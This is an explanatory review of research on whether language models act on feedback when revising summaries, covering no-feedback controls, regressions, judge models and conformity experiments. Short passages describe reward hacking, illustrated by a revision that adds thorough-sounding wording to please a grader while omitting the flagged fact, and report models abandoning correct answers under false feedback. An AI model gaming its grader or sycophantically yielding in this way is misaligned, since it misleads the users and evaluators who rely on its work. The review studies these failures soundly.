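# Measuring whether language models use feedback on summaries and other subjective tasks

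## What counts as using feedback, and why summaries make it hard to tell

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write summaries, essays and computer code on request. If the first output falls short, the model can get feedback on it and write a revision. This loop can run once or many times. The feedback can come from a user, a paid expert, a second model or a program that runs tests.

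Requests for revision are common. In *REFINEBENCH*, a benchmark for revision, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They found that about 10% of 159,134 queries asked for some revision. This figure is an estimate, because a small language model did the analysis, and only on English conversations. Some of these users said what they wanted changed, while others just asked for something better.

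*Feedback incorporation* means that a revision makes the changes the feedback asked for, and makes them because of the feedback. This is hard to establish for summaries because they have no answer key, whereas in mathematics a researcher can at least check whether the new answer is right. Showing that the feedback caused the changes also requires a separate experiment.

### Four things inside one quality score

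In an invented example, a model summarises the report of a medical trial: "In a trial of 1,200 adults with heart failure, 18% of those on the new drug went into hospital, against 24% of those on a placebo. Dizziness was more common with the drug." The trial's monitoring board had ended it after 14 months instead of the planned 36 because the drug already seemed to be working. A doctor comments that the summary omits the early stopping. The omission matters because results that lead a board to stop a trial early may be good partly by chance, so the gap between 18% and 24% may overstate the drug's benefit.

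Suppose a grader gives the first summary six out of ten and the revision seven. That one-point gain combines the effects of four things: whether the feedback was good, whether the revision fixed the fault it named, whether the model would have fixed that fault anyway, and whether the revision broke something else. To find out what the model would have done anyway, researchers tell the same model to improve the same summary without showing it the comment. This is the *no-feedback control*. Here are four ways the example could turn out, assuming the doctor is right.

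| Outcome | What the revision looks like | Does it mention the early stop? | Does the control mention it? | Rest of the summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair owed to the feedback | Adds "The board stopped the trial after 14 of 36 months because of the drug's apparent benefit." | Yes | No | Intact |
| Repair that would have come anyway | Adds the same sentence | Yes | Yes | Intact |
| Repair with a loss | Adds the same sentence and drops the one about dizziness | Yes | No | A side effect has gone missing |
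| Polish without repair | Smoother wording, same facts as before | No | No | Intact, and easier to read |

The top two rows contain the same text, so a grader can tell them apart only by using the control. The summary that no longer mentions the side effect might get the same overall mark as the original, because it gained one fact and lost another. The polished summary might well get a higher mark than the original, although the model did nothing about the comment.

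Feedback can also be wrong. If the trial had run its full course, a revision that followed the doctor's comment would have added a falsehood to the summary, and a revision that ignored it would have been better. Even correct feedback can be unusable. A model that sees only its own summary, without the trial report, cannot know when or why the trial stopped, and may invent a reason. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* that when feedback may be unreliable, a poor revision does not show whether the feedback or the model's response to it was at fault. They avoided this problem by using tasks such as writing to an exact word count, where fixed rules list every remaining error, so the feedback is always correct and complete. Nineteen models had up to eight revisions per task, and their average success still ranged from 17.4% to 99.8%, a spread that bad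 feedback cannot explain. But no such rules exist for most comments a reader might make about a summary.

The lost sentence about dizziness is a *regression*: something that was right before the revision and is wrong or missing after it. Software offers plenty of examples. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) followed coding agents, which are models that edit software on their own, through long chains of requests. Regressions made up between 37% and 55% of each model's first failures. In these cases the agent did what the request asked and broke something the request had not mentioned, usually a feature that the same agent had built earlier. (Language models assigned the causes, so the shares are rough.)

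A single score can hide the effects of a repair step, because corrected answers and newly spoiled ones can cancel out. In *RagHarnessDebugger* (2026), a system drew inferences from contracts and then tried to repair its own answers. Its first version corrected 20.9% of the wrong answers and spoiled 5.3% of the right ones. Right answers outnumbered wrong ones by about four to one, so the gains and losses cancelled out and accuracy stayed the same. The paper calls this "repair churn".

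Correcting one fault in a summary can also make another worse. *ReFeed* (Yun, Oh and colleagues, 2025) tested two existing methods for correcting factual errors in summaries. Both raised the score for faithfulness to the source from 78.0 to about 81, but completeness fell from 46.4 to 43.8 with one method and 42.8 with the other. This can happen when a model deletes a whole sentence to remove a small mistake in it. The effect depends on what the feedback is about. When the feedback covered only missing content, as the doctor's comments do, completeness rose by 15.6 points and the other two scores also rose.

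### The basic measure

With many summaries in place of one, the comparison becomes a subtraction. The *issue resolution rate* is the share of revisions that fix the specific fault named by the feedback. The basic measure of feedback use is then:

issue resolution rate with feedback − issue resolution rate in the no-feedback control

A model given 100 trial summaries, each with one important omission, might repair 90 when it sees the comment and 60 when it does not. The feedback then accounts for 30 percentage points, and the other 60 reflect the model's general ability to improve a text. Because this result is an average, we can't tell from it which of the 90 repairs depended on the comment.

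The control can greatly change how a result is interpreted. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, put known faults into good answers and had models revise them with and without a comment. The larger of their two main models fixed 95.6% of the faults with feedback and 86.3% without, so the comment added only 9.3 points of a possible 13.7. The first figure alone would have suggested near-perfect use of feedback. For a smaller model, which fixed far fewer faults by itself, the gain was more than 30 points. A small difference can therefore mean that a model makes little use of feedback or that it hardly needs it, and readers need to see both rates to tell which.

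Researchers also have to decide how much to tell the control group. An instruction to improve a text doesn't reveal that anything is wrong with it. In *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026), models translated English requirements into a formal logic, and the control group was told that the last attempt was wrong and to try again, but not where the error was. Accuracy was 9.6 to 26.5 points higher across four models when the feedback identified the error. This comparison is stricter than one against a general instruction to improve, because it excludes the benefit of merely being told that there is an error. For the trial summary, the equivalent would be to tell the model that the summary has a problem, but not what it is.

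Neither version of the subtraction counts regressions, so they need a separate check, which is hard to do well. Don-Yehiya and colleagues told the model that graded their revisions to look for regressions. But two human annotators who reviewed a sample reported that they couldn't guarantee there were none, because the subjects were too varied and the details too fine.

### Objective and subjective tasks differ by degree

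A task is *objective* if a person or program can check its output against a known answer, a test or a fixed rule. A task is *subjective* if competent people can disagree about which output is better. Long multiplication is clearly objective, and writing a love poem is clearly subjective. Summarising is somewhere in between, and some parts of a summary are more subjective than others.

Factual consistency, meaning agreement with the source, is close to the objective end. Anyone with the trial report can check whether the figure was 18%. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) had two graduate students label 2,044 sentences from machine-written summaries. About nine in ten sentences had a clear verdict, with 74% faithful to the source and about 15% unfaithful. Another 9% followed from the source only with outside knowledge, and fewer than 1% allowed two readings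 with different verdicts. In one case, an article mentioned golfers wearing a green jacket and the summary referred to winning the Masters, a fair paraphrase to anyone who knows golf. Summaries of trial reports can also depend on outside knowledge. If a report states only that the board acted "at the second interim analysis", a reader has to know that interim analyses come before the planned end to see that the trial stopped early.

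Graders do not always agree, even when the facts can be checked. *TofuEval* (2024) had pairs of annotators judge summaries of interviews and meetings. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement about factual consistency was 0.42 on one set and 0.34 on the other. Agreement about relevance was not clearly lower, at 0.25 and 0.37 respectively. But the causes seem to differ. Much of the disagreement about facts came from annotators who marked a sentence as false when the summary was merely incomplete or off topic, and better instructions might fix that. Agreement about relevance was still hard to reach after several rounds of coaching.

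People disagree mainly about what a summary should emphasize. In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025), three physicians rated how important it is for a summary of a clinical trial to answer each of 21 questions. Their ratings correlated at only 0.46 on average, where 1 would mean the same ranking. All three gave top marks to questions about the main treatment and the significant statistical results, but they differed on the rest. Three raters is a small panel, but they were doctors judging the same kind of text as in the example. They might well disagree about whether dizziness deserves one of the summary's few sentences.

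People agree more about what belongs in a summary when they know what it is for. *Neural Text Summarization* (2019) describes an experiment in which people summarised news articles. When they chose freely what to include, three or more of them agreed on the importance of only 0.627 sentences per article on average. When the summary had to answer three given questions, the average rose to 1.392. A specific comment also makes agreement easier. Doctors may disagree about whether a short summary has to mention the early stop, but once one of them has asked for it, anybody can check whether it is there. A comment like "make it read better" can't be checked this way. So the same summary can be a nearly objective test of feedback use or a thoroughly subjective one, depending on what the feedback asks for.

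In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts by rewarding the kind of summary that people preferred. They chose summarisation because it is "a subjective task" whose quality they thought difficult to measure without people. The usual automatic score, ROUGE, counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one, and it had often matched human opinion poorly. They were also concerned about AI safety. A made-up fact in a summary is easy to spot, but the researchers expected more powerful systems to make mistakes that were subtler and mattered more.

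People also often disagree about which summary is better. When Stiennon and colleagues compared two summaries of the same post, they agreed with each other 73% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Their hired labellers, after careful training, agreed with them 77% of the time. Length was part of the difficulty. A longer summary covers more but takes longer to read, and the researchers called this trade-off an arbitrary decision. When they controlled for length, people's preference for the models' summaries over the human-written ones dropped by about five percentage points. They also collected separate ratings for coverage, accuracy and coherence to see in what respects the summaries were better.

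### Why researchers avoid subjective tasks

Human graders are slow and expensive, so many studies use a *judge model*, a language model that grades or compares outputs in place of a person. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) deliberately limited *Feedback Friction*, their study of feedback, to questions with known answers. Their reason was that grading subjective work with another model could lead to "reward hacking and unreliable assessments", but they did not test this.

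*Reward hacking* happens when an output scores higher by exploiting flaws in the scoring, without improving in the quality the score is meant to measure. Suppose a judge model scores summaries slightly too high when they sound thorough. A model revising for a higher mark could add that "this rigorous trial provides robust evidence" and still omit that the trial stopped early. Reward hacking should matter more when the procedure optimizes more strongly for the score. The risk is small when a model revises once without seeing its marks, and much larger when it is trained on thousands of marks or when only the best-scoring of many drafts is kept.

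Grading can be unreliable without any such pressure, simply because the judge gets some verdicts wrong. The effect on the basic measure depends on which verdicts are wrong. Suppose a judge recognises 90% of the summaries that mention the early stop and wrongly passes 10% of those that don't. If those error rates are the same with and without feedback, the measured difference equals the true one multiplied by 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8. The 30-point difference from the hundred summaries shrinks to 24 points, which is still a clear result. Now suppose the control revisions are better polished, and the polish leads the judge to pass half of the ones that lack the early stop. The measured rates become 82% with feedback and 74% without, so a true effect of 30 points looks like 8.

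## Experiments on tasks with known answers

If a question has a known answer, a program can grade the revision, so a judge's preference for polished prose can't shrink a 30-point effect to 8 points. A model can still cheat on a fixed test, so an answer key reduces reward hacking but doesn't rule it out. Known answers also make it easier to get good feedback. This matters because a revision can fail either because the feedback was poor or because the model used it poorly. To study how well the model uses feedback, researchers need feedback that is as good as possible. The best source is someone who knows the right answer, but that isn't an option for summaries, which have no known right answer.

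Jiang and colleagues designed *Feedback Friction* around this argument, using nine tasks with known answers. They gave instruction following and translation as examples of subjective tasks to avoid.

### Ten attempts with near-perfect feedback

Each question went through a loop:

1. A model called the *solver* answers the question, and a program checks the answer. A right answer ends the loop.
2. After a wrong answer, a second model writes feedback. It sees the question, the solver's attempts so far, the right answer and, for tasks that have one, a full worked solution. Its instructions are to explain the mistake without giving the answer away.
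3. A filter searches the feedback for the answer and replaces it with "[masked]".
4. The solver gets the question again, together with all its earlier attempts and the feedback on each. The loop allows up to ten rounds.

The paper illustrates this with a problem about a man who has 58 golf balls and loses 23 on one day and 2 on the next. The solver subtracts 23 to get 35, but takes the 2 from 58 and answers 56. The feedback is that the 2 should be subtracted from 35, and the next answer is 33.

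The real tasks were mostly harder. They included contest mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH-500), trivia (TriviaQA and PopQA), multiple-choice exams (MMLU, MMLU Pro and the graduate-level science test GPQA) and five-digit multiplication, both ordinary and in base 16. The solvers were Llama 3.3, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it answers. These models came out between December 2024 and April 2025.

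Feedback came in three grades. In the lowest, the solver learned only that its answer was wrong. In the middle grade, the same model as the solver wrote the feedback and could see the correct answer. In the highest, GPT-4.1 mini wrote the feedback. In the researchers' own trials, feedback from this small OpenAI model was as good as Claude 3.7's.

Better feedback helped a great deal. With the top grade, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME and 96.5% on GPQA, which was 26.7 and 10.6 points more than it managed when it learned only that it was wrong. This is the stricter kind of comparison, in which the control group also knows that there is an error. So a paper with a pessimistic title contains good evidence that models use what feedback tells them, at least for the Llama models. (To save money, the researchers left the Claude models out of this comparison.)

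Even so, accuracy usually rose for two to four rounds and then leveled off below the *target accuracy*, which Jiang and colleagues define as the score of an ideal model that used all the feedback. Even the best models ended 15 to 25 points below the target on AIME and 3 to 8 points below on GPQA. Both Claude models came close to a perfect score on ordinary multiplication, but no model scored above 20% in base 16, even though the filter left the intermediate products in the feedback and hid only the final sum.

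Repetition seems to explain some of the shortfall. On multiple-choice questions, the solvers often repeated one or two options that the feedback had already ruled out. A model that picked one of four options at random each time would find the right answer within ten tries on about 94% of questions. To force more variety, the researchers sampled 25 answers, discarded those the solver had already given and picked one of the rest at random. Accuracy rose but still fell short of the target. Making the output more random without discarding any answers helped little.

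Jiang and colleagues had less success explaining why solvers get stuck. Neither the familiarity of the topic nor the number of reasoning steps predicted it. Different solvers mostly failed on different questions. Of the 141 multiplications that at least one Llama model never solved, all three failed on only one, so a set of impossible questions is unlikely to have caused the plateaus. An analysis that measured confidence by the probabilities solvers assigned to their own words found no link either. The published version, however, reports a link using semantic entropy, roughly how much a model's answers differ in meaning when it answers the same question repeatedly. Answers that hardly varied were the hardest to correct. The solvers' own statements did not help explain the failures, because in over 95% of cases they claimed to understand the feedback and to be willing to change their answer.

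### How much the target depends on a judge

Jiang and colleagues refer readers to their error analysis for how they calculated the target, but the analysis contains no formula. It describes how they attributed each question still unsolved after ten rounds to the solver resisting good feedback, to faulty feedback or, in a few cases, to another cause. They also mention that faulty feedback lowers the target on the base-16 task. The target is therefore probably the final accuracy plus the share of all questions attributed to resistance. For example, if a solver ends with 80 of 100 questions right and they attribute 14 of the other 20 to resistance, the target is 94 and the gap is 14. If they attributed only 8 to resistance, the gap would be 8.

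A model did the sorting. OpenAI's o4-mini read the exchanges and chose a category for each, so on this reading a judge model re-entered a design that was meant to do without one. These are the shares it arrived at for the two Claude solvers, the only ones in the published breakdown:

| Task | Resistance, Claude 3.7 | Resistance, with extended thinking | Faulty feedback, Claude 3.7 | Faulty feedback, with extended thinking |
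|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPQA | 100% | 85.7% | 0% | 14.3% |
| TriviaQA | 72.4% | 71.7% | 25.0% | 28.3% |
| MMLU Pro | 64.6% | 62.8% | 28.0% | 30.8% |

The researchers checked the sorter by having two people label a random sample of 50 errors per task. o4-mini agreed with them 96% of the time and GPT-4.1 mini only 78%, so the choice of model for sorting errors matters. The highest percentages also come from very few questions. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so a gap of 15 to 25 points is between four and eight questions, and it is unclear how that task could have supplied 50 errors to check. The 85.7% for GPQA could be six questions out of seven.

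A more basic problem is that "resistance" includes cases where the solver may not know the answer. In one of the paper's examples, Llama 4 Scout was asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution and answered wheat. After feedback to "pinpoint which crop was actually the catalyst" by reviewing the history, it answered wheat again. Scout ignored a clear hint that wheat was wrong, but the feedback was not allowed to name the right crop, and Scout could not have worked it out if it didn't already know the fact. The sorter could have chosen a category for problems beyond the model's knowledge, but it classified every failure on AIME as resistance.

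None of this affects the plateaus themselves, which come from comparing answers with a key, though there are small exceptions. A judge model graded PopQA because the dataset lists too few acceptable spellings. The worked multiplication printed in the paper also gives a total of 242,579,910, although its four partial products add up to 242,720,910. This error is probably confined to the example, since the Claude models did so well on that task. It is still uncertain how far below their potential the solvers stopped.

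The loop also can't detect regressions like the lost sentence about dizziness in the trial summary, a limitation that Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. It retries only wrong answers and keeps every right one, so accuracy cannot go down. A solver that would have abandoned half of its right answers under questioning would get the same score as one that would have kept them all.

### Tests of newer models

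The five solvers are old. Related tests of newer models used other kinds of feedback and scoring, so it is hard to tell whether those models plateau in the same way.

*On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) gave models puzzles and increasingly detailed feedback. With the best combination of prompt and feedback, GPT-5-Thinking solved 68% of the puzzles, far more than any other model. With a different prompt, which asked for step-by-step reasoning, its success rate fell steadily as the feedback became more detailed. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini solved at most 18%. Both reached that figure in a condition that only saved their progress and prompted them again, so most of their gain seems to have come from another try.

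*Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026) also included a comparison without feedback. Across eight recent reasoning models, scores were on average 5.6% higher when the models produced their own feedback and 11.1% higher when the feedback came from a check of the answer. Models that did better to begin with tended to gain more. Don-Yehiya and colleagues saw the reverse with planted faults, where the larger model gained less because it repaired most faults without help. Stronger models may use feedback better but also need it less, and which effect is larger will depend on how hard the task is for them.

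Success rates in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* also vary widely, which suggests that some current models show hardly any friction on tasks with simple rules, while others still fail most of the time. In *REFINEBENCH*, Lee and colleagues found that strong models incorporated nearly all of the feedback when it listed exactly which criteria an answer had failed.

### Counting what changed, cell by cell

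Detecting regressions requires checking the parts of an answer separately. *In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) does this with logic grids. A grid describes a row of houses, each with an occupant, a drink, a hobby and so on, and clues such as "The person who likes milk is Eric" allow only one way of filling it in. After each attempt, a program finds the wrong cells and gives the right value for up to four of them without masking anything, for example "the name of House 1 is Eric, not Alice".

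Choi and colleagues compare each grid with the next one and calculate three shares:

- the *correctness-preserving ratio*, the share of right cells that are still right
- the *feedback acceptance ratio*, the share of wrong cells named in the feedback that are now right
- the *correction through reasoning ratio*, the share of wrong cells *not* named in the feedback that are now right.

The last of these measures whether the model makes the other changes that a correction requires. Each name belongs to exactly one house. If the model put Eric in House 2 but he lives in House 1, House 2 also needs a new occupant, even though the feedback didn't mention that.

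Take an invented grid of three houses and four attributes, which has 12 cells. A first attempt gets 7 right and 5 wrong, and the feedback names 2 of the wrong ones. Two models revise it:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right cells kept | 6 of 7 (86%) | 7 of 7 (100%) |
| Named wrong cells fixed | 2 of 2 (100%) | 0 of 2 (0%) |
| Unnamed wrong cells fixed | 0 of 3 (0%) | 1 of 3 (33%) |
| Right cells after the revision | 8 of 12 | 8 of 12 |

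Both models went from 7 correct cells to 8. Model A made every change the feedback asked for, but it introduced a new error and made none of the further changes that its corrections required. Model B ignored the feedback and fixed a different mistake on its own. Both would score zero on most benchmarks, which count only fully correct grids.

In the main experiment, three small models from 2024 and 2025 (Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B) revised their grids over ten turns. They kept more than 90% of their correct cells throughout, but the share of named cells they fixed fell as the conversation went on, most sharply after the fifth turn. The share of unnamed cells they fixed eventually dropped below 10%. When the researchers reran each turn without the earlier conversation, the models kept less of what was correct, but two of the three followed corrections through better. Long conversations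 seem to encourage copying. The solvers in *Feedback Friction* were much larger models, but they also saw all their failed attempts each time, which may partly explain why they plateaued. When Choi and colleagues tested models of 27 and 70 billion parameters over five turns, acceptance of feedback declined less.

Their proposed remedy is for the user to edit the model's answer instead of sending a message. The user corrects the mistake and deletes whatever depended on it, and the model continues from there. By the last turn, this raised the share of completely correct grids from 69.0% to 92.2% for Qwen, from 77.1% to 90.6% for Gemma and from 65.2% to 79.0% for Llama. Part of this gain is almost automatic, because the correction is already in the text and the model only has to leave it alone. On other tasks, the edits may also have added knowledge, because the user was played by GPT-5-mini,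 a stronger model than any of the three. On GPQA, Gemma reached 27.0% with ordinary feedback and 53.2% with edits, but it also reached 51.6% when it received the edited text as an ordinary message. Nearly all of the gain here therefore came from GPT-5-mini's correction rather than from having the model continue from the edited text.

The experiment had no control without feedback, so the model might have corrected some of the named cells anyway. The correction rate for unnamed cells gives only a rough idea of how many, because the program is designed to name the most critical errors, and fixing those can help with the rest.

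Models succeed much more often when the feedback contains more of the answer. In a variant of the grid experiment, the feedback said only that a value was wrong, for example that the name in House 1 was not Alice, without giving the correct name, Eric. After five turns of this feedback, Qwen had completed 1.7% of grids, compared with 35.6% when it was given the right values. Gemma had completed 1.0%, compared with 42.1%. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) reports a similar result in 50 text-based adventure games. Feedback that gave the location of the error, the faulty value and the permitted alternatives raised the success rates of two small models by 44 and 42 points over a raw error message. Most of that gain disappeared when the alternatives were removed. Presenting the feedback as structured data rather than ordinary prose made almost no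 difference.

Studies describe both copying a supplied value and working one out from a hint as using feedback. These are different abilities, and a model can be good at one and very bad at the other. This difference may explain much of the apparent conflict between the plateaus on AIME and the near-complete uptake of feedback elsewhere.

### Feedback that is wrong

With an answer key, researchers can also give a model feedback they know is wrong. This is useful because a model that accepts every correction would look ideal in all the experiments so far.

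Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, tested 23 open-weight models released between 2023 and 2026. Each model first answered a question alone, then answered it again after being told that several other models unanimously favoured a different answer. These peers were invented, and they gave a wrong answer if the model had been right and the right answer if it had been wrong. *Resistance* is the share of right answers that the model keeps when the peers are wrong. *Receptivity* is the share of wrong answers that the model changes to the right one.

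| | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance | 74.9% | 41.1% | 17.8% |
| Receptivity | 59.6% | 70.0% | 94.3% |

SimpleQA consists of obscure factual questions, so a model can't reason its way to an answer and has little basis for disagreeing with its peers. On MMLU, by contrast, the model kept about 40% of its wrong answers even though the peers gave the right one. But it could not know whether the peers were right. The solvers in *Feedback Friction* could not know whether their feedback was right either, because their prompt did not mention that the feedback's writer had seen the answer. Some of the apparent stubbornness could be reasonable doubt about the feedback.

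Some of the answers that models gave up were lucky guesses, so losing them matters little. When Hussain and Nielbo counted only answers that a model had already kept after one peer gave a wrong answer, the share that switched to the group's answer fell from 22.8% to 14.7% on MMLU and from 54.8% to 34.4% on GPQA. The content of the message mattered more than its tone. Peers who expressed certainty were less persuasive than peers who only stated their answer, and peers who added a one-line reason were slightly more persuasive.

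Hussain and Nielbo then tried to make models harder to mislead. They tested five instructions that asked for an immediate answer, four of them from earlier studies. Whenever an instruction clearly raised resistance, it also lowered receptivity. The most effective one on MMLU raised resistance by 7.9 points and lowered receptivity by 15.3. They wrote the fifth instruction to avoid this trade-off by telling the model to decide on the merits. It raised resistance by 4.9 points and lowered receptivity by 10.7.

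Asking the model to reason before answering was a partial exception to the trade-off between resistance and receptivity. On the MMLU subjects where one can derive the answer, such as mathematics and physics, reasoning raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. It changed neither much on subjects that depend on recall, and the trade-off returned on GPQA, where these models seldom complete a correct derivation. The authors divided the subjects after seeing the overall pattern, which is a weakness, although a rater who knew nothing of the study put 56 of the 57 subjects in the same group. It is still a plausible explanation that a model can tell good feedback from bad only if it has some way to check it.

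When the feedback consists of nothing but a verdict, there is not even a proposed answer to check. Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, trained a model to predict the products of chemical reactions and then told it that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was. They examined one model with 8 billion parameters, built on Qwen3 from 2025, at three stages of its training. It dropped between 22% and 32% of its right answers and rescued about 6% of its wrong ones. Unusually, the study has two controls, a neutral request to review the answer and a completely fresh attempt. These are the results for the final stage:

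| Second turn | Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became right |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral request to review | 3.6% | 1.8% |
| Statement that the answer is wrong | 32.3% | 6.4% |
| Fresh attempt, no feedback | 25.1% | 17.4% |

*Feedback Friction* retries only wrong answers, which can hide a drop in accuracy. The chemistry model got 41.6% of reactions right at first, but only about 32% after being told it was wrong. If the researchers had kept the right answers and retried only the wrong ones, the same behaviour would have appeared as a rise to about 45%. A fresh attempt without feedback would have raised accuracy further, to about 52%. Any study that retries only failures therefore needs a control that gets the same number of retries without feedback.

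Aneesh and colleagues argue that an ideal model would ignore the statement, since it carries no information about the reaction. That seems a little harsh, because a model that is wrong more often than right has some reason to believe a critic. The low rescue rate is stronger evidence against the model. It changed many answers but rarely found a better one, and it was less successful than if it had started afresh. The study did not run this test on its larger model, so the result may not hold for more capable systems.

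Capable models can also change their answers after feedback without using what it said. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026), models played students with a particular misconception and received feedback that did or did not address it. Every model scored close to zero on the study's measure of sensitivity to the content of the feedback. Models that could solve the problem unaided switched to a new answer at high rates whatever the feedback said. Weaker models responded more to the presence of detailed feedback than to its relevance. A Qwen3 model with extended reasoning switched more often than the version without it, and was less sensitive to what the feedback said. These results suggest another control, in which the model receives feedback meant for a different mistake. For the trial summary, that could be a doctor's comment on some other summary.

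### What carries over to summaries

The doctor's comment asking for a mention of the early stopping says what to add, and the details are in the trial report. This is much closer to "Eric, not Alice" than to a masked hint about a contest problem, so a model would probably fail to carry out such a comment less often than the plateaus on AIME suggest. The decline in acceptance over long conversations is a more relevant concern, because people often revise a text many times.

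A program can check whether a solver has reached the correct answer of 33 golf balls, but not whether a summary has fully addressed a comment about emphasis. If the doctor writes that the side effects deserve more weight, one more clause might be enough, or the summary might have to open with them.

Whether a model should resist feedback also depends on the kind of comment. If a comment wrongly claims that the trial ran its full course, a model with the report can check this and should refuse to write it. Hussain and Nielbo expect that looking things up would help models just as deriving an answer does, though they haven't tested this. But if one doctor wants more about side effects and another wants less, neither is wrong. A good model would follow each in turn, so a high resistance score would count against it.

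The three cell-level measures would be useful for summaries because they separate repairs from regressions, but they require a list of cells. A researcher could list the facts in a summary, though it would be harder to list its emphasis or flow. When Choi and colleagues had people revise summaries, they replaced the three counts with ratings from 1 to 10. Even with a complete list, summaries would differ from logic grids, where a model never has to spoil a right cell to fix a wrong one. Adding the sentence about early stopping to a summary of fixed length means cutting something else. If the model cuts the sentence about dizziness, whether that is a regression or a sensible choice depends on what the reader needs.

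## Human raters and users judging revised summaries

People have to judge whether a revised summary answers a comment, because no program can do so reliably. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, needed such judgments because they wanted to train models on written comments. Stiennon and colleagues had trained theirs on people's choices between two summaries, which don't show what was wrong with the rejected one. In the new method, a model writes a summary, a person comments on it, and the model produces several revisions. A program then picks one revision of each summary, and the researchers train a model on the chosen revisions, which is only worth doing if the revisions act on the comments.

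### A checkable task first

Before they turned to summaries, the researchers tried a task with known answers, and they repeated it a year later in a much larger study. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023), a program builds sentences out of insults, such as "You are such a jerk, and a nice person, and an idiot." The model has to remove one to three named words, here "jerk", and leave everything else alone. An answer counts only if it matches the target sentence exactly, so the test also catches unwanted changes to the rest of the sentence. It hardly needs a no-feedback control, because a model would rarely guess which of up to ten insults to remove.

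The largest version of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020 with 175 billion parameters, got 38.5% of the sentences right in both studies. A version with 6.7 billion parameters got fewer than 9% right, and smaller ones almost none. The researchers concluded that only the largest models could use feedback accurately, which is generous, since the largest model still got about three in five sentences wrong. They used models of that size for the summaries.

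### Using the comment and improving the summary

The 2022 study covered 100 Reddit posts, and the researchers wrote the feedback themselves. For each post, the model produced 20 revised summaries, and a program chose the one closest in meaning to the feedback. Human evaluators found that 72.0% of the chosen summaries incorporated at least one point from the feedback, compared with 15.0% when the model revised without seeing it.

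For the 2023 study, the researchers hired 31 annotators through Surge AI, a data-labelling company, and gathered comments on 5,000 posts for training and several hundred more for testing. They asked the annotators to address each summary's most important shortcoming. In the training set, 77% of the comments were about coverage, 16% about accuracy and 5% about coherence. The doctor's complaint about the missing early stop would count as a coverage comment. This time the model wrote five revisions per summary, and the same model chose among them by answering whether each incorporated the feedback.

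Scheurer and colleagues then asked crowd workers whether the revision incorporated the most important point of the feedback. They also had people rank the summaries by overall quality, which shows how often each kind of revision was ranked above the first summary. Both evaluations used a set of 500 posts.

| How the model revised | Revisions that fixed the most important point | Wins against the first summary |
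|---|---|---|
| Without the comment | 30.8% | 59.4% |
| With the comment | 49.6% | 63.9% |
| With the comment, best of five | 57.4% | 69.1% |

The model fixed 49.6% of the faults when it saw the comments and 30.8% in the control, where it didn't know what the faults were. The comments therefore account for 18.8 percentage points, and the 49.6% alone would overstate how often the model acted on them. The control rate is probably high because the first summaries were short, averaging 29 tokens (words or pieces of words) when the limit was 48. A model that tries to improve such a short summary will often add something, and sometimes it will add what the annotator found missing.

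The 26.6-point difference between 57.4% and 30.8% can't be credited to the comments alone, because the revisions written with comments were selected from five tries and the control had only one. If each revision written without the comment had an independent 30.8% chance of fixing the fault, at least one of five would fix it 84% of the time. The real share would be lower, since some omissions are harder to guess than others, but a model that used the comment to choose among the five could still find some that fixed the fault by chance. A matching control would give the revisions written without the comment the same five tries and the same selection.

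The same objection applies to the 2022 result, where the best of 20 revisions beat a single uninformed one by 57 points. That difference is still much larger than in 2023. The two studies used different standards, and "at least one point" is easier to meet than "the most important point", but the control did worse under the easier standard, so the standard can't be the whole explanation. The comments probably matter more. Scheurer and colleagues note that in 2022 their own comments often conveyed what the revision should include, while the annotators' comments were more varied. In the logic grids, too, models did far better when the feedback supplied the right value than when it only ruled out a wrong one.

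The crowd workers also judged that 74.0% of the summaries the annotators had written from scratch addressed the most important point. The paper presents this figure "for reference" and observes that the writers had not received the feedback. But the same annotator wrote both the comment and the summary for each post, so the writer already held the opinion in the comment. The 74.0% is therefore neither a second no-feedback control nor a clean upper limit. Oddly, a quarter of the summaries did not satisfy their own author's complaint. Perhaps 48 tokens left too little room, or perhaps the crowd workers understood the comment differently from its writer. If such misunderstandings were common, even a perfect revision would have scored well below 100%.

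If revision made no difference, the revised summary would win half of the preference comparisons, counting ties as half a win. When the model revised with the comment, its summary won 63.9% of the time, a gain of 13.9 points. Revising without the comment gained 9.4 points, so about two thirds of the apparent benefit of feedback did not depend on the feedback. Even for the best of five revised summaries, revising without the comment produced about half of the gain.

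The comments added 18.8 points when people judged whether the revision had fixed the fault, and 4.5 points when they judged which summary was better. The standard errors on the preference rates are about two points each, so the 4.5-point difference could be partly chance. It should also be the smaller of the two, because people judging overall quality count regressions and unrelated polish as well as the repair. Overall preference is therefore a weak measure of whether the model used the comment.

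### Length beat the model's choices

To compare ways of choosing among the five revisions, Scheurer and colleagues had people rank the summaries for 200 other posts. They then calculated how often each method's choice beat a revision picked at random:

| Method of choosing | Wins against a random choice |
|---|---|
| Closest in meaning to the comment | 48.3% |
| Model's answer on whether the revision used the feedback | 56.0% |
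| Models trained on 5,000 human preferences | 61.8% and 63.3% |
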